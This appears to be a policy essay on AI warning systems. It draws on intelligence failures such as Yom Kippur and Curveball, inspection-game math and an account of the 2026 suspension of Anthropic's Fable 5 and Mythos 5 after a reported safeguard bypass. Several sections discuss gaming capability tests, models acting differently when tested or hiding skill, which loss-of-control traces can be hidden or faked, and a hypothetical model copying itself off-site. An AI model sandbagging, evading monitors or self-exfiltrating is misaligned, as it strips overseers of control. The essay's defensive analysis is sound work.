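May and October are still linked in a narrower way. Zeira's department had predicted in May that there would be no war, and there was none, which strengthened its position in the autumn regardless of what the reservists had been doing. Shalev's reminder to Meir is direct evidence that officials used May as an argument.

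Other causes look at least as strong. Israeli intelligence believed that Egypt would not fight until it had bombers able to reach Israeli airfields and missiles able to threaten Tel Aviv. The belief came from an excellent source close to Egypt's leaders, and it had once been true. But Egypt then decided that it could rely on anti-aircraft missiles instead, so the absence of bombers was no longer reassuring. The 2013 article adds that fighter aircraft from Libya and Iraq had already reached Egypt in April, which met Israel's own condition for expecting war. It also notes that the Israeli government had told the army to prepare for war by the end of the summer. Chorev puts more weight on Israel's confidence that it could absorb an attack with acceptable losses. The evidence suggests that the events of May contributed, but not that they were the main cause.

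Silence also misled Israel's leaders. Meir and Dayan were certain that secret listening devices in Egypt would alert them to an attack. The Wilson Quarterly (2014) quotes the historian Uri Bar-Joseph's finding that the devices were switched off and that neither leader knew. Egypt had obtained one some months earlier, so officials had restricted the use of the others to protect them. The devices that were off would have been silent whether or not Egypt was about to attack, so their silence gave no evidence either way.

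Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War* describes an intern at the US National Security Agency who correctly concluded in September that war was imminent and gradually won over colleagues. The agency's rules did not allow it to issue finished assessments, and the CIA was sceptical when she briefed it on 4 October.

The most useful Israeli measures did not depend on seeing through the deception. After Hussein's visit, Dayan sent an extra armoured brigade to the Golan Heights, although he still thought war unlikely. This doubled the number of tanks there and, in Brookings' judgement, saved the front. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* (Even, 2019) credits the chief of staff, David Elazar, with managing the risk by putting the regular army on high alert and reinforcing the front line on 5 October. Grabo similarly argues that if the American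 fleet had routinely dispersed, the attack on Pearl Harbor would still have been a surprise but would have done far less damage.

### Inspecting at random

Whaley thought that a defender who suspects deception has few good options, and that acting at random is a poor one. Randomness is much more useful to a defender who can inspect the other side. Game theorists model this situation as an *inspection game*, in which one party decides whether to cheat and the other decides whether to check.

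Suppose a developer gains 1 unit by hiding a dangerous test result if nobody finds out, and loses 9 units if an inspector catches it. If the inspector checks a share *q* of cases at random, cheating gives the developer an average of

(1 − q) × 1 − q × 9

The developer gains nothing on average from cheating when the inspection rate *q* is 10 percent, and should expect to lose at any higher rate. The inspector can leave nine cases in ten unchecked because the developer does not know which ones they will be.

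The result assumes that inspections always find cheating and never accuse an honest developer, and that the penalty always follows and cancels the gain. It also assumes that the developer can't predict or influence the choice of cases, neither gains nor loses by being honest, and cares only about its average result. Relaxing some of these assumptions changes the required rate considerably.

| Situation | Inspection rate that removes the incentive |
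|---|---|
| Gain of 1, penalty of 9, every inspection finds cheating | 10% |
| Penalty of only 4 | 20% |
| Inspections find cheating half the time | 20% |
| Gain of 9 | 50% |
| Inspections find cheating 5% of the time | No rate is high enough |

The last row matters most for AI. If a test would usually miss a concealed dangerous capability, even constant inspection can't deter developers from concealing one. A company that expects to dominate a market by releasing a model first may also gain a great deal from concealment, while no fine can take more than the company owns. A criminal group or a foreign government may not expect to face any penalty.

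An inspector who decides each time whether to inspect will be tempted to stop once cheating seems rare, and then cheating becomes worthwhile again. For example, if an inspection costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 100 units when it uncovers cheating, it is worthwhile only if the chance of cheating is above 1 percent. A law or contract that fixes the inspection rate in advance removes the temptation to stop, because the inspector must keep checking even after years of finding nothing. Heavier penalties for cheating don't remove it, since they don't change what an inspection costs or prevents.

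### Tests that developers can prepare for

When an AI company publishes its capability thresholds, outsiders can hold it to its promises, but the company knows exactly which result it needs to avoid. It could lower a model's score without reducing the danger nearly as much, either by training the model to refuse the kinds of questions that appear in the test or by removing just enough material from its training data.

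Evaluators can check whether a low score on a published test reflects a real reduction in skill by testing the same skill with new questions. If a model does badly on the published test but well on an equally hard unpublished one, its developer has probably tuned it to the published test, on purpose or by accident. If it does equally badly on both, the reduction is more likely to be real.

Developers can also get a low score without changing the model by testing it with few tools, little computing time or unhelpful instructions. AISI limits computing in its trend tests to keep the results comparable, but a company could choose a similar limit because it makes failure likely, and still publish only accurate numbers.

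Choosing which results to report has a similar effect. Suppose a model's true ability is 65 points, a score of 60 or more triggers the alarm, and luck typically moves a result by about 10 points in either direction. A single test has a 31 percent chance of scoring below 60. A developer that runs five tests has an 84 percent chance of getting at least one such score, and could find a plausible reason to report only that one. To prevent this, developers can commit in advance to the number of runs, the computing budget and the rule for combining results, and then report every run.

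Commercial pressure favours weak tests, because a strong test can delay a product. But a company that misses a danger may face lawsuits, regulation and the loss of its customers' trust, and many of its researchers want to know the truth. These incentives are not evidence that any company has acted on them.

OpenAI's announcement that Astra might have reached the highest level of cyber capability was, in Jervis's terms, only a signal, and it could even have worked as advertising. But OpenAI also paused internal work and delayed parts of the release, against its immediate commercial interest, which made the warning more believable. AISI's later tests independently supported the warning. A company that announces a model is safe and releases it on schedule gives much weaker evidence, because it would want to do the same if the model had tested badly.

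A good test result can mislead even when the developer is honest and careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models can behave differently when someone is testing them.

### Which traces are hard to hide or fake

*Signals in the Noise* describes 12 outside traces of loss of control, which differ in how easily someone could manipulate them. The paper does not rate the traces separately for hiding and faking, but we can roughly judge five of them from what each requires.

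| Trace | How hard to hide | How hard to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic to companies that run AI models | Hard, if the agent depends on a frontier model | Easy, because ordinary products send the same traffic |
| Great skill applied to a trivial goal | Easy, by doing less | Hard without the skill |
| Conversations that users share publicly | Hard, if many people use the system | Easy, because anyone can edit text |
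| Purchasing records and regulatory filings | Risky, because false filings can be illegal | Slow and expensive |
| Activity at a pace no human could sustain | Easy, by slowing down | Easy, with a simple program |

The absence of a sign is stronger evidence when the sign is hard to hide, and its presence is stronger evidence when the sign is hard to fake. Network traffic is hard to hide and unusual skill is hard to fake, so the two complement each other. If an agent depends on a frontier model but has sent no traffic to any provider, it is probably not running, though traffic alone would prove little. The use of expert hacking skills for a trivial task is a strong warning sign, but an agent that shows only modest skill may be holding back.

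The researchers expect network traffic to become a more useful sign as AI systems do more of their reasoning while they run. They also suggest looking for anomalies in billing records. Checking these would make decoys more expensive, because anyone imitating a large rogue agent would have to pay for the computing. But normally only the providers and their customers can see those records.

The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has already documented hundreds of incidents from shared conversations with AI systems. Because text is easy to fake, a few conversations that AI companies have confirmed against their own logs are stronger evidence than a large number of unconfirmed ones.

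All these ratings can go out of date. For example, if agents move to their own hardware, the absence of traffic will be as misleading as the absence of Egyptian bombers was in 1973.

### Secret or published indicators

Publishing indicators helps an adversary avoid them, so a good published test can be less reassuring than a weaker one kept secret. If tuning lets dangerous models pass the published test as often as in the example with four fifths of the signs hidden, a clean result lowers the chance of danger only from 10 percent to 8.4 percent. A secret test that caught half of dangerous models, like the one in the earlier example, would lower it to about 5 percent.

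Keeping indicators secret also has drawbacks. Outsiders can't criticise an indicator they have never seen, or notice that a company has moved its threshold after an awkward result. A secret rule is also a poor deterrent, since developers don't know what would break it. Secrecy also tends to keep information from people on the watchers' own side. KGB officers abroad never saw the list their reports were meant to inform, and Israel's leaders did not know that their listening devices were off.

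Developers and the public should know the rules: which capabilities count as dangerous, what evidence triggers a response, what that response is, how often inspections take place and who can overrule the result. Publishing these rules doesn't show a developer how to pass a particular test. The case for secrecy is strongest for the exact test questions, the dates of random inspections and the details of some of the monitoring.

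An independent body would have to hold the secret part, because a developer that wrote its own hidden test would know what was in it. The body could reduce the loss of accountability by letting a few outside reviewers examine the tests in confidence and by publishing old tests once it has replaced them. It could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each test in advance, which is a short code computed from the test file. The code reveals nothing useful about the test's contents, but anyone can use it later to check that the inspectors did not alter the test after seeing the results.

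Even a secret test becomes less useful as inspectors reuse it. If they send questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer can record them, and after a few inspections it may know the test as well as if it had been published. Inspectors therefore need either a steady supply of new questions or a way to run the model on computers that the developer can't observe.

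## What to do with unconfirmed reports

An *unconfirmed report* is a claim that has reached the warning system but that nobody has yet checked independently, such as an employee's claim that a company hid a bad test result or a customer's claim that a model's safeguards have failed. Ignoring such a report may mean missing a real danger, but treating it as proven may do serious harm over a mistake or a lie. Intelligence services and public health agencies have decades of practice with unconfirmed reports. The US government had much less in June 2026, when one led it to make the AI company Anthropic suspend its two most capable models.

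### Grading the source and the claim

British naval intelligence developed the *Admiralty code* during the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. An officer rates each report's source with a letter and its content with a number.

| Source | Content |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
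| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtfully true |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: reliability cannot be judged | 6: truth cannot be judged |

A possibly true claim from a usually reliable source is graded B3. The letter depends mainly on how often the source has been right before, and the number on how well the claim fits what analysts already know. Officers are supposed to choose the two separately, because an honest source can repeat a false rumour and a habitual liar sometimes tells the truth. F and 6 mean that there is no basis for a judgement, not that the source or claim is bad. An AI company employee reporting wrongdoing for the first time would get an F, however honest they are.

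In practice, officers tend to base one grade on the other. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes an earlier study of a US Army exercise in which B2 made up 74 percent of all ratings. The six matching pairs, from A1 to F6, made up 87 percent. Some matching is natural, since good sources pass on more true information, but so many B2s look like habit. In a follow-up, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with the model answers 15 percent of the time about the source and 49 percent of the time about the content, and a flow chart of simple questions did not help them.

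Samet asked 37 army captains what the grades meant to them. Only about a quarter treated the two scales as independent. Each captain was fairly consistent, but different captains attached very different probabilities to the same grade. A report marked "probably true" could therefore lead one reader to act and another to wait.

Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) had 74 intelligence analysts and 175 other people rate information labelled with Admiralty grades, which score the reliability of the source and the credibility of the information separately. When people rated the same item twice, their answers were less consistent if the two grades conflicted. Reports of an unprecedented danger often have conflicting grades. For example, if a trustworthy engineer says that a model has done something no model has done before, the source is reliable but the claim is unlikely.

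Irwin and Mandel, two Canadian defence researchers, argued in 2019 that fixed scales hide how subjective these judgements are. They recommended numerical probabilities that analysts revise as new information arrives. Samet had suggested using a single number in 1975. A number is easier to use in Bayes' rule, but it does not show whether the doubt is about the source or the claim, which need different checks. Analysts can preserve this distinction by recording the two grades as well as the number.

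More than one person should probably assess each unconfirmed report. *Better Together* tested an American standard for intelligence work by having 15 people score the reasoning in 64 reports. Individual scores were unreliable, but combined scores had good to excellent reliability, and the study recommends at least three raters.

The code can also mislead careful users. If an analyst grades a report 1 because a second report agrees with it, and then treats the second report as further evidence, the analyst has counted the second report twice. The grades also cover only whether a claim is true, not how much danger it would imply, so an A1 report can still describe something minor.

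### Three reports or one

Suppose a claim has a 1 percent chance of being true before anyone reports it, and each report has a likelihood ratio of 4. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 64, from 1:99 to 64:99, which is a probability of 39 percent. If the second and third reports copy the first, the odds rise only to 4:99, or 4 percent.

Analysts often can't tell whether matching reports are independent or copied, and even a small chance of copying matters a great deal. Suppose a claim is false and each source has a 10 percent chance of making it anyway. All three sources would make it in only 1 case in 1,000 if they were independent, but in 1 case in 10 if two of them repeated whatever the first one said. Three matching false reports are therefore much more likely to come from copying than from three separate mistakes, unless copying is very rare.

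| Chance that the second and third reports are copies | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 0% | 39% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 100% | 4% |

A 10 percent chance that the two extra reports were copied removes most of the evidence they seemed to add. Tracing the existing reports to their sources can therefore be more useful than collecting another one.

The best-known failure of this kind began in 1999, when an Iraqi chemical engineer, later code-named "Curveball", sought asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence officers that he had helped to build biological weapons laboratories on trucks. They passed his statements to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which turned them into almost 100 reports. An American commission concluded in 2005 that virtually all the intelligence on Iraq's mobile biological weapons laboratories had come from him, and that he had made it up. Analysts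 should have counted his reports as one, because they all came from the same source.

American intelligence officers could not question Curveball themselves before the war. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, described the laboratories to the United Nations Security Council and cited three other sources. The Defense Intelligence Agency had issued a notice the year before labelling one of those sources a fabricator, but the people who prepared the speech did not connect the notice with him.

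Physical evidence also contradicted the story. Satellite images showed a wall where Curveball said the trucks drove in and out of a building. Analysts suggested that the Iraqis had put up a temporary structure to deceive them. That was possible, but the analysts were treating evidence against the claim as evidence of Iraqi cunning, much as the Stasi had done with calm behaviour. No one found the laboratories after the invasion, and in 2011 Curveball admitted that he had lied to bring down Saddam Hussein.

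### How the World Health Organization checks rumours

Governments have reason to keep quiet about an epidemic, because news of one can ruin tourism and trade. The World Health Organization (WHO) therefore doesn't wait for official notifications. Between July 1998 and August 2001 it verified 578 outbreaks, 56 percent of which were first picked up by a Canadian system that scans news reports. The WHO has also said that more than 60 percent of its first reports of outbreaks come from unofficial sources. Unofficial sources are thus often early, but how often they are wrong can't be calculated from these figures, which leave out the rumours that turned out to be false.

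The International Health Regulations, a treaty revised in 2005, set out how the WHO must handle unconfirmed reports. Article 9 allows it to use reports from any source, but it must assess them and try to verify them with the country concerned before acting on them. It must also share the information it has received, and may keep the source confidential only if it can justify doing so. Article 10 gives the country 24 hours to reply to the request, or at least acknowledge it, and to supply the public health information it has. The WHO must offer to help assess the risk. If the country refuses this help and the danger is great enough, the WHO can share what it knows with other governments.

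This procedure lets the accused government respond but doesn't give it a veto. The deadline applies to providing information, which a government can usually do within a day even if it can't yet stop the outbreak.

The WHO cannot force anyone to meet the deadline. On 31 December 2019 its staff in China noticed a public statement by the Wuhan health authorities about cases of pneumonia, and its monitoring system picked up a message about them within hours of its posting to an email list for disease specialists. The WHO asked China for information on 1 January and again the next day. Chinese officials replied on 3 January, after about twice as long as the rules allow.

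### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model, both of which were offline three days later. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations, for finding and repairing software flaws.

The sequence below draws on Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). All times are Washington time.

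| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon tells senior officials that its researchers have found a way around Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Both models are offline for everyone |
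| 26 June | The department allows some American organisations to use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the remaining restrictions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone.

#### Where the report came from

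*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the problem. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials during a call scheduled about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, but also stressed his concern about the hacking abilities of all leading models, including those of other companies. The order that followed applied to one company. An administration official told Axios that no other model was as capable as Mythos.

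Amazon had conflicting interests. GeekWire reports that Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to spend $100 billion on Amazon's cloud services over ten years. Amazon stood to lose so much from a shutdown that it had a strong reason not to invent a problem. But it also competes with Anthropic and, as a cloud provider, wants good relations with the government. One source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon to test the model, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). It is unclear whether this is true, and Amazon would not discuss the details.

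At least five other companies also called officials on the Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios. If each had found its own way around the safeguards, the calls would have been much stronger evidence than Amazon's report alone. But if the companies were passing on concern about Amazon's finding, their calls should have added almost nothing to that evidence. Public accounts do not show which happened, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential bypass.

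The government and Anthropic had been in dispute for months over military use of the company's models. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. One reason was that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to the list of those allowed to use Mythos after officials had approved an earlier version. Amazon's report may therefore have triggered a decision that some officials already wanted.

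#### What each side knew and said

Anthropic said the order gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a bypass. It reviewed a written report that it believed was the basis for the order. The company argued that the bypass was narrow and that the model had found only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find too. In its view, recalling models over problems of this size would stop nearly all new releases in the industry.

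Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises a different account from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the safeguards or withdraw the model, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused. Sacks thought any bypass giving access to a cyberweapon was serious by definition. Officials told Axios they had spent hours trying to persuade the company, but a source at Anthropic said the first call came with the 90-minute deadline.

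The formal reason for the order was broader than the bypass. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in the letter to Amodei, cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models. In a second and far more serious unconfirmed report, Semafor said officials suspected that a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Nolan notes that the basis for the suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

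Outside specialists mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who heads a security company, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her and told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. Andrew Morris, who founded another security company, said the report showed that Fable 5 could find flaws in at least four programs, but called this a long way from dangerous. More than 100 security experts and executives signed a letter asking the government to lift the order, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. The letter is weaker evidence than the two specialists' comments, because many of the signatories may have relied on Anthropic's description of the report.

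#### What would have confirmed or weakened the report

On 30 June Anthropic confirmed the central claim, that Amazon's researchers had found a way around the safeguards. It also disclosed, as its first statement had not, that in one case the model had produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. The dispute was about how dangerous the bypass was, which the Admiralty code does not grade.

A few checks could have helped to answer this question.

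| Check | Result that would raise concern | Result that would lower it | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give other models the same tasks | Only Fable 5 succeeds | Weaker models also succeed | Anthropic found that weaker models succeeded |
| Try the bypass on other kinds of attack | It works on many | It works on one | Anthropic says it gave access only to routine defensive work |
| Search the records of Fable 5's use | Strangers used it to prepare attacks | Only testers used it | No published result |
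| Ask the other companies how they knew | They made separate discoveries | They had heard of Amazon's | Unknown |

The first check provides the most information for the effort. A list of minor flaws is weak evidence of a serious bypass if models without any special abilities can produce the same list. If every serious bypass would yield such a list, but so would 80 percent of trivial ones, the likelihood ratio is only 1.25. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. Other public models were available in June, so government testers could probably have made this comparison within a day or two.

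The first check shows only that Amazon's examples were harmless. An attacker might have used the same bypass for something harder, so the second check was also necessary. Most of the published results come from Anthropic, which wanted its product back, but they are still fairly persuasive because competitors and independent researchers can repeat the comparison with other models. Anthropic also said that government researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

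#### Smaller measures

The safeguard Anthropic introduced on 1 July blocks the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic could perhaps have introduced a cruder filter in June, which would have blocked even more harmless work for a few weeks, so its critics have a point. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

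The company could also have searched its records for other uses of the bypass. It keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, so on 12 June it still had everything since the release. A search could have tested the suspicion about China without anyone losing access.

The government had narrower options too. Amazon had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic had deliberately given selected organisations Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards. The bypass was therefore no new reason to cut off those organisations, though the fear of foreign intelligence services might have been. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the letter of 26 June that exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department could have included those exemptions from the beginning.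 For the longer term, Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish the technical criteria that make a model a concern.

Officials could also have set the order to expire after a few days unless they renewed it. They could still have acted again after it expired. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that when Lutnick lifted the restrictions, he reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

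Because these measures are less disruptive than a worldwide shutdown, they make sense at a lower probability of danger. Officials might still have preferred the shutdown if they had good evidence that a foreign service was using the bypass, but they have not published any. On the public evidence, the report justified a rapid fix and a search of the records, but not the withdrawal of both models.

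### Where a report should go

The WHO has a procedure for handling rumours, but Amazon's warning reached the government through a conversation about another subject. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) calls this a "pickup game", in which government and industry made up the rules as they went along. Several proposals and laws would give such reports a regular channel.

#### A clearinghouse

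The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, proposes in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* that a coordinator within the US government receive evidence of capabilities that could be used for harm or defence. The coordinator would sort the reports and send the important ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can analyse the danger and prepare for it. IAPS also wants developers to accept reports from independent researchers and to agree on a common vocabulary for describing and ranking them.

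In June, a clearinghouse could have asked the other companies how they knew about the problem, and could have sent Amazon's report to technical testers before the report reached a cabinet member.

*An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee) recommends that reports go to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, and that Congress require developers to submit their test results to it. But the bureau also administers export controls, the power that the government used against Anthropic, and developers may be less candid with an office that can shut down their products. Nolan quotes a policy researcher's warning that the June order could make AI companies less open with the government. Mandatory reporting reduces this problem for formal test results, but not for early suspicions that a company can decide not to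 write down. A separate office that receives and checks reports, but cannot impose restrictions, would be safer.

Part of this system may already be coming. President Trump's executive order of 2 June provided for a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has promised to take part. The clearinghouse was not ready when Anthropic released Fable 5, and officials complained that the company had not waited for it.

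#### A fusion center

Hersman argues for a threat fusion center that would combine information from government and AI companies. A company knows what its model can do but rarely knows which foreign programmes or terrorist groups are trying to obtain those abilities. Intelligence agencies may know this but keep it secret. The suspicion about China in June was a claim of this kind, and Anthropic's records could have helped to test it.

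Hersman thinks the need is greatest in biology, where attacks are very rare and companies and government have no established way to share what they know. Cyberattacks are common, and organisations already exchange information about them. A fusion center would be more useful than a clearinghouse when a report can only be understood alongside secret intelligence, but it would be harder for outsiders to check. As Curveball's case shows, secrecy around a source can make it harder to discover that everyone is relying on the same person.

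#### Reports from users and researchers

Anthropic has a public channel through which security researchers can report bypasses of Fable 5, and is creating a team to watch its main channels day and night. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a scale for how serious a bypass is. Anthropic proposes grading a bypass by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easy the method is to find. The scale would add a grade for severity, which the Admiralty code lacks. But a company that grades reports about its own products has an interest in low grades, so an outside body should be able to review the grades.

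The shared conversations that the Loss of Control Observatory collects can reveal behaviour that no tester had thought of, and they can be collected without companies' cooperation. The posts need to be traced carefully to their origin, because ten people who share the same screenshot are one source. A link to a conversation stored by the company is harder to fake than a screenshot, but it may leave out earlier instructions that explain the behaviour. A rise in the number of posts could also reflect wider use of AI agents or more interest in the subject. The collection is therefore better for finding new types of behaviour to investigate than for measuring how common they are.

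#### Legal duties and protection for employees

California and the European Union both require developers of the most advanced models to report certain incidents.

| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026 | AI Act, with enforcement for general-purpose models from August 2026 |
| Who receives reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
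| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Protection for those who speak up | Employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks | Employees, contractors and former staff who report breaches of the Act |

California's law covers deaths or injuries from stolen models or loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Members of the public can also send reports. Large developers must let employees report dangers anonymously within the company and give those who do monthly updates on its response.

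The European code gives companies two days to file a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Companies can correct these reports later. The AI Office also opened an anonymous channel for whistleblowers in November 2025.

Both laws deal mainly with harm that has already happened, and neither would clearly have required a report about the bypass of Fable 5, which had caused no injury or damage. Amazon's researchers were not Anthropic's employees, so the Californian protection would not have applied to them. OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face is a harder case. It injured no one, so Californian law would require a report only if it counted as deception of the developer, and lawyers could disagree about whether a hacking test was designed to provoke such deception.

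The longest deadlines are also slow for a warning system. A 15-day wait would have covered nearly the whole suspension of Fable 5. A duty to acknowledge an official question within 24 hours, as in Article 10 of the health regulations, would help with reports that are serious but not yet confirmed. Neither law has an equivalent rule for such reports.

### A procedure for the first days

Suppose a government office receives an anonymous report that a company's new model has copied itself to a server outside the company. Before the report, the office put the chance of this at 1 percent. It judges that such a report is four times as likely if the model did copy itself as if it didn't. The chance is now about 4 percent, which doesn't justify a shutdown but is much too high to ignore.

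The office first records the message in its original words, with the date it arrived and the date of the alleged event. It grades the source F, because it knows nothing about the sender, and the content 6, because it has nothing to compare the claim with. It also records how serious the matter would be if true. Three people do this separately before they discuss it, so that the first opinion does not sway the others.

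Next, the office traces the report's origin. If it can still reach the sender, it asks whether they saw the copy themselves, saw a record of it or heard about it from a colleague. When a journalist calls the next day with the same story, the office asks where the story came from before counting the call as a second report. It can tell other analysts that two reports have the same origin without naming the source. The office should also ask what the source stands to gain, though a source with something to gain may still be right.

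The office then looks for evidence that does not depend on the sender. It asks the company for an initial answer within 24 hours and for records of data leaving its network. It also asks the hosting provider whether the server exists and what it has received, because the company has an interest in the answer. Suppose this check would support 80 percent of true claims and 8 percent of false ones. If it supports this claim, the chance that the claim is true rises to about 29 percent. If it doesn't, the chance falls to just under 1 percent. The office should choose checks whose results would differ most depending on whether the claim is true. Confirming that the model is very capable would help little, because the result would probably be the same either way.

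The company should take some protective steps before it confirms the report. It can preserve its records before automatic deletion removes them, change the passwords that the model could reach, block traffic to the suspected server and assign someone to keep watch. These steps take little effort, are easy to undo and help even if a human thief rather than the model made the copy.

Before the office imposes a more burdensome measure, it sets a review date, perhaps three days away. It also names the person who will decide and writes down which findings would justify extending, narrowing or ending the measure. If the checks are still incomplete on that date, the measure ends unless that person renews it and gives reasons.

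## False alarms, lost trust and graded responses

An office that follows this procedure will usually find nothing wrong. Each false alarm triggers an unnecessary measure and may also lead the people alerted to take the next warning less seriously. Researchers have studied this "cry wolf" effect most closely in American tornado warnings, about three quarters of which are false.

### Evidence from tornadoes and floods

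In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios, meaning the share of warnings that no tornado follows. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and injuries 14 to 32 percent higher, other things being equal. False alarms affected casualties about as much as lead time did. Simmons and Sutter concluded that forecasters could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

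Their data did not include what residents did after a warning. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, interviewed people within a month of a storm to find out. Their coefficients imply that if a county's false alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a resident took any protective action were about 18 percent lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39 percent lower.

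Yet residents did not seem to know their county's record. Almost two thirds rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the actual false alarm ratio was above 50 percent in most areas and did not predict their ratings. If residents didn't know the record, they can't have consciously discounted warnings because of it. They may have picked up local habits, or the counties may have differed in ways the survey did not measure. Trainor and colleagues urged significant caution about the result.

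A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that the actual false alarm ratio in their county did not predict whether they had taken protective action. Those who believed false alarms were common were slightly *more* likely to have acted. But the survey may have had too little variation to detect an effect, because the ratio averaged about 88 percent in these counties and was 100 percent for nearly a third of participants. *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*, a study of 419 residents in Japan after a heavy rain warning in 2023, found that believing false alarms were common had no significant effect on protective action.

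Together, these studies suggest that false alarms sometimes reduce the response to warnings, but they don't support the claim that people generally stop listening. False alarms may also delay people's response. After repeated false alarms from a siren in the American town of Carnation, a resident told Nautilus that she would still panic if it sounded, but would wait and try to find out whether the danger was real.

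### Fewer alarms or better ones

A controlled experiment avoids the differences between counties. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), 354 students managed a virtual road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile if the chance of frost was at least 20 percent. A computer advised most of the students when to salt, but the chance of frost at which it recommended salting varied between groups.

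| Chance of frost at which the computer advised salting | Nights with advice to salt | Share of that advice that was false | Compliance score | Trust (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 1.05 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 1.16 | 2.6 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 1.17 | 2.7 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 1.00 | 2.8 |

A compliance score of 1 means that students' decisions matched the advice no more closely than those of people who never received it would have by chance. Students complied less when the computer gave the most false alarms, but also when it gave the fewest, perhaps because it then missed more freezing nights. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) quotes the researchers' view that false alarms may be "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore warnings.

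Half of the advised students also saw the probability of frost, and this helped more than reducing false alarms. Among students with the 20 percent threshold, seeing the probability cut the average expected cost from about $1,050 to $991 a night. Perfect decisions would have cost $920. Raising the threshold to 30 percent without showing the probability cut the average only to $1,033, a difference that could be due to chance.

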